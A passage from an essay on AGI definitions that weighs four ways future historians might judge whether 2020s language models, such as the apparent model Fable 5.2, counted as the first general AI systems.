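People have often overrated a new machine until they had used it for a while, so some caution about first impressions is justified. Others tend to underrate each new achievement. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny they ever doubted the latest achievement and name another that would really impress them. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to worry if AI solved a Millennium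 Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize. Two of the problems in the table are on that list. His memory of what colleagues would have said may be affected by hindsight bias, and agreeing on a reason to worry is different from agreeing on a definition of general intelligence. Still, people who did name a test in advance should explain why if they now ignore the result.

### Four possible verdicts

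A historian in 2060 may decide that the models of the 2020s were the first general AI systems, though crude ones, just as ENIAC was a crude early computer. Some users already come close to this view. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there.

This verdict would gain support if the general systems of 2060 turned out to be the same sort of model with more training and better memory. Historians could also rerun the old models, as people have done with ELIZA and the Logic Theorist. If Fable 5.2, with its weights unchanged and a much better harness, could do whole jobs that nobody got it to do in 2026, it must have had most of the necessary ability all along. This test is possible only if someone keeps the weights, and the long disappearance of Eurisko's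 code suggests that they might be lost.

A harsher historian could call the same models narrow despite their enormous range of tasks, because that range might be limited to computer work that someone can state clearly and check. The evidence would be that models did well at what their developers had paid to teach them and much worse at other tasks. If a later system could learn a trade from a few weeks of practice, today's models would look, by contrast, like a large collection of skills that developers had paid to add.

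The third possibility is that there was no first general system, because the change was gradual. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has compared the definitions of AGI to a region with vague borders that people are approaching. With borders that vague, people can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Historians would favour this view if systems met the various definitions years apart and no single release stood out from those before and after it. The evidence so far fits this view best. Under one scheme ChatGPT was already "Emerging AGI" in 2023, a model passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, and in July 2026 the best agent still failed more than four fifths of the freelance projects.

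Finally, historians might stop distinguishing between general and narrow systems. Eighteenth-century doctors treated fevers as separate diseases, classified by how often they returned. Once doctors could identify the infections responsible, these classes lost most of their use, though nobody had shown that fevers weren't real. "General" and "narrow" could lose their use too if benchmark scores stopped sharing a common factor and a profile of separate abilities predicted a system's performance much better than its overall level. It could also become hard to say what counts as one system. Fable 5's freelance work already came from one agent doing the job and another criticizing it. A historian studying a company run by thousands of such agents may not find it useful to ask which of them was general.
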